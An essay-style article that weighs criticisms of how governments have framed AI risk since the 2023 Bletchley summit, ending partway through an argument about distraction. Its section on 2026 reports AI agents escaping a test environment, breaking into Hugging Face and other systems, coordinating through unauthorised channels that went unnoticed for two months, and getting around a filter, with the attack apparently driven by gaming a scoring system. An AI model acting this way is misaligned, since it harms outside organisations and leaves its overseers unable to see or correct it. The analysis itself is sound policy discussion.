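# Criticism of government AI risk framings from the AI ethics and AI safety camps

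## How governments have described AI risk since the Bletchley summit

Governments first jointly described the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Since then they have issued declarations at three more summits, backed two editions of a scientific report and opened state bodies that test AI models. One group of critics argues that governments began by exaggerating dangers that may never arrive, while another argues that they later said little about the worst dangers.

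Both camps are arguing about risk framing, meaning officials' choices about which AI dangers to name, how to group them and which to treat as urgent. People can accept every fact in an official text and still object to its framing. A government that holds a summit on biased hiring software will invite different people, fund different tests and draft different laws from one that holds a summit on AI-designed pathogens.

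### Two camps, roughly drawn

The AI ethics camp consists of researchers, unions and rights groups who prioritize present harms, power and accountability. Present harms are those that deployed AI systems already cause, as when a bank relies on a biased credit score or an employer uses software to dismiss a worker unfairly. The AI safety camp consists of researchers and campaigners who prioritize catastrophic risk from advanced AI. They worry most about loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

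Some people belong to both camps, and much of the research would fit in either. British officials drafting the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, took comments from Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for challenging exaggerated claims about what AI can do, and from Paul Christiano, known for research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. The paper suggests that discrimination by a biased model is "a kind of alignment problem", because the developers did not intend it. On that view, the two camps are partly studying the same failure at different scales.

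### British policy before the summit

The UK hosted the first summit and wrote most of the early texts. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how, in the years before the summit, British legislators and regulators concentrated on unfair outcomes from existing systems, while the young AI safety movement wrote about severe harm from future ones. In October 2016, a House of Commons committee raised concerns about bias. In 2018, a House of Lords committee considered the prospect of superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It also proposed that Britain host a global summit by the end of 2019 on the ethical deployment of AI. As late as July 2022, ministers were asking regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical" ones.

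After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, concern grew that this approach was inadequate. In 2023 the British government founded the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models, and called the Bletchley summit. Britain had been due to hold a summit four years earlier, on a different subject. The AI ethics camp's concerns, which had largely been the official ones for seven years, now took second place on the agenda.

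### The papers that set the agenda

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, published in the autumn of 2023, set out the summit's scope. It began by defining AI safety very broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI of any type, including psychological and economic harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether they affect one person or the whole world. An unfair dismissal caused by AI counts as a safety problem under that definition.

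They then narrowed the summit's scope to two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as a bad actor using new AI capabilities to help carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. The other was loss of control, which they linked to advanced systems that people would want aligned with human values and intentions.

They also limited the summit to frontier AI, officially defined as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. The definition has no fixed threshold of size, cost or ability, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it in 2026. Officials added a few narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering, and left out low-risk narrow systems and general-purpose models behind the frontier. Credit scoring and face recognition mostly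 run on narrow systems, so much of what the AI ethics camp studies probably fell outside the summit before anyone had compared its urgency with anything else.

Officials anticipated the complaint. They wrote that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias and discrimination, or mass automation, and that existing processes could best address these. They cited the UK's own white paper on AI regulation and international work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), at the Council of Europe and in the Hiroshima AI Process, an effort by the G7 countries to agree on conduct for AI developers. This division of labour is reasonable so long as the other forums address those harms. Officials also planned to limit the summit to around 100 people and to collect wider views at four workshops beforehand, run with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing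 Institute and the trade body techUK.

The UK government then published the discussion paper on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit, with two companion reports. One drew on intelligence assessments of how generative AI would strengthen attackers up to 2025, and the other, from the Government Office for Science, contained scenarios out to 2030. The government had softened its line a little by the time the paper came out. In the press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, officials kept misuse and loss of control as the focus but added that delegates would also discuss election disruption, bias, crime and online safety.

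The discussion paper was broader still. It first listed conditions that could make every risk worse, including missing safety standards, weak incentives for companies to invest in safety, and the concentration of market power in a few developers. Concentrated power is a common concern in the AI ethics camp, and it appeared near the front of this paper for a safety summit. The paper then sorted risks under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Societal harms included the spread of false information, disruption to jobs, and models that absorb and magnify the prejudices in their training data. Misuse included biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation.

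The drafters described two routes to loss of control, which could reinforce each other. The gradual route starts with harms that already happen. Organisations deploy systems that do harm in unexpected ways, such as recommendation algorithms that increase the viewing of extremist content or medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. The organisations keep using these systems because they are cheap or still do as well as people, and competition pushes them to hand over more decisions. As production comes to depend on AI, taking back control becomes harder, and society may drift into a state that no developer intended and that is hard to reverse. A reader from the AI ethics camp could accept most of the early steps in this route.

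In the other route, AI systems themselves act to gain influence and reduce human control. According to the drafters, a system would need both the disposition to act that way and the capability to overcome people's countermeasures. It could have the disposition because a bad actor had instructed it to act that way or because it had acquired unintended goals in training. The drafters looked at three relevant abilities, which were manipulation, offensive hacking and autonomous replication (copying itself and surviving online without help). They judged that the systems of 2023 showed early signs of some of these, but not enough to pose a significant risk, and that no system could yet replicate on its own.

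The paper reported that experts disagreed about loss of control. Many thought it very unlikely, others thought it a real possibility and potentially permanent, and some saw the whole discussion as a distraction from present harms. The paper called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and stated that its contents were not government policy.

In one passage near the start, which fits neither camp, the "overarching risk" is a loss of trust in AI that would permanently deny people its benefits. On this view, the government should deal with the other dangers largely so that people keep adopting the technology. The idea was a remark in an introduction in 2023, but something close to it had become the main theme of a summit by 2026.

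### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit on 1 November 2023. The UK had convened the summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The signatories included China, the United States, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and most of the larger European states. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

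Critics in both camps quote *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as published on the UK government's website, but they tend to quote different paragraphs. The signatories first noted that AI was already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it posed significant risks there. They listed issues that needed attention, including human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy. They called all of these issues "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

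In the next paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration, the signatory governments said that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI, either from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, and called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of such risks.

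The wording treats the two sets of concerns similarly, calling present harms urgent and frontier risks especially urgent. The signatories' plans for addressing them differed more. They welcomed other forums' efforts on rights, bias and privacy, but adopted their own agenda for frontier AI. They would identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them, and each country would develop policies to match, including evaluation metrics, testing tools and more openness from developers. They also resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. The British government had announced the same division between present harms and frontier risks in the autumn.

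None of this committed countries to much. They could classify risks according to their own circumstances and act "as appropriate", and critics later raised the looseness of this wording as a separate objection.

### Three categories of risk

World leaders at Bletchley also asked for a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The writing team had full discretion over the content, and the governments do not necessarily endorse it, but the report is the closest thing to a common official vocabulary for AI risk.

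Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort risks into three categories. Malicious use is harm by people who set out to do it with AI's help, such as a fraudster who generates fake messages for a scam. Malfunction is harm from a system that fails to work as people intended, such as an assistant that gives a user misleading advice. Systemic risk is harm from the wide adoption of AI across society and the economy, such as a fall in demand for early-career writers, and it can arise even where every single system works properly. (The European Union's AI Act has a different meaning for "systemic risk", closer to large-scale harm from a powerful model.)

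Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a type of malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. The 2023 discussion paper gave it a separate heading. They define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", so a temporary inability to stop a system would not qualify. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant areas. They also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release.

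The second edition (2026) is narrower than the first (2025), which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. It keeps to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves the broader concerns to other bodies, in particular a new scientific panel at the United Nations. It gives two practical reasons: careful analysis is worth most at the frontier, where uncertainty is greatest, and the narrower scope is meant to complement the UN's work. This is still the British argument of autumn 2023, except that the broader concerns are now left to a different forum.

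### From Seoul to Geneva

At the next summit, in South Korea in May 2024, leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A day later, ministers from a larger group of countries described severe risks in more detail than anyone had at Bletchley. They named models that could meaningfully help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission. They planned to work on thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign in Seoul.

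France, the next host, chose different goals. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* page lists wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI, a smaller environmental footprint, and effective and inclusive global governance. The final statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) also published, set six priorities, including narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and shaping the future of work. Safety appeared as one adjective in a list and in a short paragraph, in which the signatories commended the work at Bletchley and Seoul and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

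That same year both governments renamed their testing bodies. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, notes that CAISI still convenes an international network of safety institutes.

India hosted the February 2026 summit in New Delhi and opened it to some 300,000 people. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published a declaration with seven pillars, most of them about spreading AI's benefits through cheaper access, skills, scientific research and economic growth. Under the pillar "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsing countries recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", and policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the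 public interest. The declaration mentions neither bias nor loss of control. The United States endorsed it, a year after staying out of the Paris declaration, and Brookings took this as a hint that Washington would accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation.

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, announced the dates in July 2026 at a UN dialogue on AI governance, and La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) outlines the plans. The Swiss want all countries, including developing ones, to take part in AI, and closer links between rule-making, science and practical use. Speaking for some forty governments in the Freedom Online Coalition, Rösti also said that arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions should be recognised as threats. That list is closer to the AI ethics camp's than anything in the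 New Delhi text, though it comes from a coalition speech, not a summit agenda. In August the Swiss government set the summit's strategic direction, planned a budget of nearly 6 million francs and chose Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to run it, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

| Date | Event | Official focus | Who signed or acted |
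| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity; ministers name severe risks | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Access, innovation, work and sustainability | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| 2025 | New names for the UK and US safety institutes | "Security" in the UK title; "Standards and Innovation" in the US title | UK and US governments |
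| 19 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit declaration, New Delhi | Wide adoption and shared benefits | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva AI Summit | Participation by all countries; governance that works in practice | Switzerland as host |

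## The charge that governments inflated speculative risk

More than 100 organisations told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, in an open letter that his Bletchley summit was focused on the wrong dangers. The TUC (the Trades Union Congress, Britain's union federation) published the letter on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. The signatories called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier AI, and contrasted these with harms that people feel "in the here and now", such as algorithms firing workers, lenders marking applicants down for their postcode, and police forces using discredited software to predict crime.

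The TUC organised the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Cantwell-Corn's press release, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, lists Amnesty International, Privacy International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories. In it, the organisers shortened the complaint to "speculative risks".

Damini Satija, who ran Amnesty International's Algorithmic Accountability Lab, likewise warned against "speculative discourses" on existential threats and asked governments not to build their commitments on "alarmist narratives". Her examples of harm came from the welfare state. The Dutch tax authorities had used a discriminatory AI system to look for fraud in child-benefit claims, and some of the families were still waiting for justice. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions had tried similar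 technology and unfairly put disabled people under investigation. The week before the summit, Sunak had praised AI as a way to catch benefit cheats. Satija saw this as promoting a kind of system that had already harmed people while he prepared a summit on harms nobody had yet seen.

A smaller group made the case from inside the summit in the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), signed by seven organisations and five individuals. People usually describe it as a statement by 11 organisations, the count given in Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*. The signatories wrote that there was already "a decade's worth of evidence" of harm from existing systems, including discrimination, privacy lapses and damage to competition. They asked governments to enforce current laws, then add independent testing, legal liability and stronger regulators.

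The signatories called action on present harms "critical groundwork" for dealing with later ones, and did not deny future risks. One of them, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is a think tank that works on extreme risks. The magazine's account is much harsher than the text. It describes the signatories as accusing the summit of a disservice to the world and mentions sentient machines that enslave humanity, but the signatories wrote about neither.

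Harris (2023) delivered the best-known line the same day, in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. She described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased face recognition.

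Harris conceded more to Sunak's agenda than the open letter's signatories had, though the line sounds like a rebuke to it. She said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons were "without question" profound threats, asked governments to address the "full spectrum" of risk, and announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same speech. She did not mention loss of control. Her argument depends only on counting the harm to the person who suffers it, not on any danger being speculative. British officials used "existential risk" to mean human extinction or the collapse of society, while Harris used "existential" to mean a total loss to one person. Both uses are defensible, but a word that covers both a cancelled healthcare plan and the end of civilisation is not much help to a minister deciding what to do.

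Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), had been making a more radical case since the spring. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Its first footnote cited a paper by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. According to DPTribune's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four rejected "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and objected to language that "inflates the capabilities of automated systems". They wrote that real harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", in a passage that appears in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Their complaint about inflation was that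 campaigners had exaggerated what the machines could do, which is a separate matter from whether anyone had exaggerated the odds of disaster.

### The argument and its premises

Put together from these texts, the case against Bletchley runs as follows.

1. Deployed AI systems already do serious harm, and researchers have documented it.
2. The catastrophes on the summit's agenda are speculative.
3. Governments should give priority to the dangers with the best evidence behind them.
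4. At Bletchley they gave priority to the speculative ones.

Critics conclude that governments inflated speculative risk. The signatories of both 2023 statements added that work on present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones. If they are right, the conclusion is easier to accept, because a government that starts by addressing biased software loses little time on anything else. Some critics also argue that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from present harms, but that is a claim about how audiences respond, and the argument above does not depend on it.

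Nobody in government disputed that AI already does harm. The priority rule is more open to question. It works well for dangers that recur, because a government can wait for evidence and then act, but badly for those that happen once and can't be reversed. A state that followed it strictly would have licensed nuclear reactors without containment buildings until the first meltdown. The critics reply that engineers could work out in advance how a reactor would fail, and nobody can do that for a rogue AI. Whether this reply holds depends on what they mean by "speculative".

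### Three meanings of "speculative"

The critics sometimes call a risk speculative because nobody has observed a case of it. Most of the unions and rights groups meant this in 2023. The open letter contrasted "remote" risks with harms that people already feel, and Satija answered speculation with a list of scandals. Elena Simperl, a computer scientist at King's College London, drew the same contrast in City A.M.'s *AI*, a report on reactions to the Bletchley Declaration. She regretted the emphasis on frontier models over systems from the previous ten years, whose harms journalists and incident databases had recorded.

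Others use "speculative" to mean that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability. This differs from objecting that the harm has not happened yet, since engineers can estimate the odds that an unbuilt bridge will collapse. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, made this complaint in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They called much of the research behind the warnings "junk science" because outsiders could not reproduce it, companies kept the details secret, and the tests did not measure what they were supposed to. One of their examples was OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, which nobody could check because OpenAI would not describe the data.

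The third complaint is that the causal story leading from today's AI to catastrophe is wrong, whatever odds are attached to it. Bender and Hanna wrote that large language models "have no understanding of what the text means, let alone the ability to reason", and compared them to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. If they are right, the idea of a model turning on its makers misunderstands what a model is, and giving it even a low probability is a mistake. Gebru and her co-authors came close to this view when they traced every harm to the people and companies that deploy the systems.

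These complaints call for different evidence. One documented case is enough to refute the claim that there are no cases, but it is almost no help against the claim that the odds are unknowable. The causal complaint makes the strongest claim of the three and is the easiest to refute, because it implies that certain things will not happen.

### What the government's papers claimed

British officials never wrote that catastrophe was likely. The UK government's discussion paper called catastrophic loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed" and cited Bender and Hanna's article twice for the sceptics' view.

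The disputed sentence is in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), a companion report from the UK government's Office for Science, which found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI, if misaligned or inadequately controlled, could pose an existential threat. The next paragraph added that many experts saw "very low likelihood and few plausible routes", and that others worried about how anyone could independently test claims about hypothetical systems. A page earlier, the report said that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient", a statement the open letter's signatories could have cited in their support.

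Most readers learned of the report through the news. *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI*, published by the Irish site The Journal, put the alarming half in the headline and the experts' doubts in the second paragraph. This was accurate, but it left casual readers with the impression that officials had found evidence of a threat. The government is partly responsible for that impression because it chose to release the papers alongside a prime ministerial speech about new dangers and new fears.

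The official papers don't support the charge if inflating a risk means overstating its probability, but the charge is stronger if it means giving the risk more attention than the evidence warrants. Loss of control was one of only two risks that defined the summit's scope. The other was misuse, which the open letter's signatories tended to include in the same complaint, although the evidence for it was stronger. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries from the first day's discussions, the roundtable on misuse concluded that existing models of GPT-4's class already made attacks "slightly easier" for less skilled people.

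The first day was also broader than the critics had feared. Four of its eight roundtables were on risks, including one on loss of control and one on harm to society. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who also signed the attendees' statement, chaired the roundtable on society. Its summary describes known risks from frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights" and equality; Harris had also used the word "existential". The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* reports that Jack Stilgoe, a University College London professor and a critic of the existential-risk agenda, wrote that he was "pleasantly surprised" by the Declaration's wider range of risks. Simperl was still worried after reading the Declaration.

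### Is "we cannot rule it out" a reason to act?

"Insufficient evidence to rule out" a risk is a very weak claim and does not by itself justify action. It would be equally true if the chance were one in five or one in a billion, and officials could have written it about many disasters that no ministry has a team for. It becomes a reason to act only if the harm would be very large or permanent, there is a believable way for it to happen, and the burden of responding is small compared with the harm it might prevent.

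*Future Risks of Frontier AI* did describe some routes. Two were close to those in the discussion paper: a system that resists correction, and a gradual increase in dependence on AI. In a third, one company becomes so dominant that its flawed models run many key systems at once. The paper also listed abilities that would make these outcomes more likely, such as evading shutdown, cooperating with other AI systems, and behaving differently in training and in use. It acknowledged that there was no agreed way to measure these abilities.

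In the discussion paper, officials made only a small request, writing that the risks required further research "regardless of likelihood". Taken literally, that is wrong, because research into a sufficiently unlikely risk wastes money. But research is cheap, so even a fairly low likelihood can justify it. The roundtable on loss of control went further. Its summary raises possible restrictions on some frontier development, "or potentially even a pause", while also stating that current models posed no existential risk. A pause could cost a great deal, and being unable to rule out the danger is far from enough to justify one. That would require a rough estimate of how likely the danger is.

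### An invented example

The figures in this example are made up. Suppose AI has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 0.001 × 10,000,000, or 10,000 deaths a year. Now suppose that faulty medical software kills 500 people a year and that nobody disputes the figure. By this arithmetic, the catastrophe is twenty times worse, although it has never happened. The table shows how the result changes with the assumed chance.

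| Assumed yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths a year | Compared with 500 known deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100,000 | 200 times as many |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 20 times as many |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | Twice as many |
| 0.005% | 500 | Equal |
| 0.001% | 100 | One fifth |
| 0.0001% | 10 | One fiftieth |

The ranking of the two dangers reverses at 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Anyone who uses this argument to rank them has to know whether the true figure is above or below that threshold, and the critics reject this input.

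Experience can't establish the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The probability of ten years without one is about 99% if the yearly chance is 0.1%, and about 99.9% if it is 0.01%. Because a quiet decade is almost equally likely either way, it can't show which figure is right, though the higher one implies ten times as many expected deaths.

The remaining evidence is expert opinion. The Office for Science called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that can draw on too narrow a pool of expertise, and it found small samples and selection bias in surveys about future AI. It asked its own experts when the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most mental tasks, might arrive, and their answers ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. It also noted that many who thought AGI was imminent had a commercial interest in it. Any probability of catastrophe based on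 those answers has the same weaknesses. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK's upper house, also reports disagreement about when, "if ever", active loss of control will become a significant risk.

A more general objection to the method is that it ranks almost any extinction scenario, even a far-fetched one, above the faulty software. If the assumed death toll rises from 10 million to 8 billion, the catastrophe needs a probability of only about one in 16 million to outweigh the software.

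Defenders of the arithmetic reply that declining to estimate a probability does not make it zero. A government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as if the probability were too low to justify spending, whether or not it has done the calculation. That seems right, and it makes the calculation useful for finding out what someone would have to believe to justify a spending decision, but almost useless for setting a budget.

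Even agreement on the probability would not settle the ranking, because a policy might prevent only some of the expected deaths. If a research programme cut the 0.1% chance by one hundredth of its value, it would save 100 expected lives a year, while a recall of the medical software might save nearly all 500. The attendees at Bletchley made a similar point when they asked governments not to let research needs delay action on problems "that we already have the tools to solve". Measuring risks in deaths also biases the comparison, because it leaves out harms such as wrongful arrest.

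Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face and one of Gebru's co-authors, would reject the table. She told Scientific American that regulation should begin with how to protect people, and that she had started to worry that any focus on risks helps companies. If people have a right not to go to prison because of a machine's mistake, the expected harm from something else doesn't cancel that right. This is the most consistent position for a critic who distrusts the inputs, but people also have a right to life, so a government that protects rights still has to decide how much to spend against threats to life that it can't measure.

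### The break-ins of 2026

In 2023 the evidence on loss of control favoured the critics, and participants in the Bletchley roundtable on the subject recognised this. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired the discussion. The UK government's published summary describes the systems of the day as "relatively easily controlled" because they needed a person to prompt them, generally failed at planning over time towards a goal, and could do little in the real world. It adds that future models would probably improve on all three, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control.

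None of the three reasons still applied by the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long series of actions on their own) escaped a test environment at OpenAI during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) summarises what emerged afterwards. METR, an independent evaluator, found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated with one another, and that some had recognised their actions as unethical and gone ahead. According to OpenAI, the agents had first opened unauthorised channels in May. The company noticed in mid-July, after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

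Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during security tests. The Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare portal in June. Researchers reported that OpenAI agents had hit a UN trade data hub more than 16,000 times between April and June, getting around a filter that blocked them. A UN scientific panel called the Hugging Face case one of "the clearest real-world warnings yet" that people could lose control of AI.

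After this episode, the claim that "nobody has observed a case" is no longer true of loss of control in the plain sense. For about two months, OpenAI could not correct its agents' behaviour because it did not know about it. The episode seems to fall short of the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, since Torreggiani and colleagues report no difficulty in stopping the agents once the company had noticed them. Failing to detect the behaviour is less dramatic than a machine refusing to switch off, but it is more worrying, because a company won't stop its agents if it doesn't know that it needs to.

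The evidence has weakened the causal complaint more. The discussion paper described risk arising from unintended goals, a kind of scenario that critics had called imaginary. METR found that the Hugging Face attack probably grew out of the agents' efforts to game their scoring system, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. Bender and Hanna argued that machines could not go rogue without understanding, a word they reserve for people. These agents went some way toward going rogue, though whether they understand anything remains unsettled.

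Most of the known cases come from security tests, where hacking is part of the exercise, so they are a poor guide to how often models would attack outsiders in ordinary work. Human error also played a part. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that testers had told its models they were in a simulation when a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Cheating on a test, even in a way that harms outsiders, is also very different from trying to gain power over people.

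The break-ins do little to support the much larger claim that AI could cause extinction. *Future Risks of Frontier AI* says that to pose an existential threat, a model would need to control systems with significant impacts, such as weapons or finance, and use them while making every countermeasure ineffective. The agents of 2026 reached a software platform, a health portal and a statistics site. The closest to a financial case was a serious leak in South Korea, where an open-source AI hacking tool exposed data on more than 65,000 people at several institutions, but no one lost control of a bank.

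The break-ins don't supply the missing probability either. To get from a count of break-ins to a chance of extinction, someone would have to estimate how often a break-in leads to something worse, and how often that leads to something worse again, and nobody has data on either step. Sensible people could also disagree indefinitely about how much more likely such break-ins are in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. In the invented example, suppose a person had put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.001%, below the line of 0.005%. If she thinks the break-ins are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, her estimate rises to 0.002% and her priorities stay the same, but if she thinks they are ten times as likely, it rises to 0.01% and catastrophe becomes her top priority.

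Critics who ask for an observed case of AI causing human extinction set a test that no warning could pass in time, because such a case would come too late to act on. It is fairer to ask for observed cases of the intermediate steps toward it, and some existed by the end of 2026.

### Critics who still hold the charge

Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that company warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", a remark that the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) repeats. She said this two months before the Hugging Face breach became known, so it shows only what she thought beforehand. The argument has continued since the break-ins, with other critics restating the charge.

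Much of what the critics wrote in the autumn was about motive. Industry insiders had issued a new round of warnings in September, reviving the old debate over whether AI could escape human control, according to PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026). Richard Seymour replied in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk of extinction are really announcing that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. The science writer Philip Ball similarly argued in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons,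 while executives get very rich.

A company's commercial interest in a claim is a reason to check it, as the Office for Science warned about industry statements in 2023, but it doesn't make the claim false. The argument that companies exaggerate risk to sell their products also fits the events of 2026 badly, because so much of the evidence came from outside the companies. Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI had noticed it, METR investigated, and the Australian government reported the attack on its own portal. It is also hard to see how failing to notice for two months what its own agents were doing would help a company sell its products.

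Gebru makes a better argument in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), an interview from 1 October. She again called claims of existential risk overblown, and said that, to escape liability under existing law, technology leaders market their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". A month later, Duran (2026) introduced another interview with her, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, by asking whether the apocalyptic storyline was a marketing scheme to consolidate power.

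Gebru's description fits the break-ins fairly well. An agent that attacks a stranger's servers in pursuit of a test score is certainly faulty and unreliable, and the company that let it out is an obvious defendant. But her description omits how skilled these agents were. An unreliable credit-scoring program makes mistakes within the task a bank has given it, while an unreliable agent that can break into other people's computers makes mistakes wherever it can reach, and its reach grows with its skill. Gebru may be right that liability law is the proper tool. But the part of her 2023 charge that accused others of inflating these systems' capabilities is much harder to defend now than it was in the week of the Bletchley summit.

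## Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms

A critic of the Bletchley agenda could accept that loss of control is a serious risk and still object that talk about it leaves less attention for biased software and unfair dismissals. Similarly, a hospital that spent its whole safety budget on preparing for an earthquake would neglect infections on its wards, even if the earthquake was likely. The break-ins of 2026 don't refute this objection, and may make it more pressing, because they gave ministers a good reason to talk about catastrophe more.

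Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues made the charge directly against governments in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024). Most of them worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They wrote that the Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima process had given priority to speculative catastrophes, which had opened a "visibility gap" around harms already happening. To close that gap, they reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories. Their review is good evidence that present harms are well documented, but it has little bearing on how ministers spend their time. They also stopped searching the research databases in July 2023, months before the Bletchley summit.

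### The argument and its hidden premise

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the distraction argument from editorials, interviews and blog posts. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from real harms today because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation, helps companies turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

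The argument needs another premise to get from the effects to the conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues point out that critics assume a zero-sum relationship between risks, in which whatever one gains another must lose. A simpler version of the argument that includes this premise is as follows.

1. Talk of catastrophe increases the attention, money or law-making time that goes to catastrophic risk.
2. The total available for AI is fixed.
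3. So less is left for present harms.

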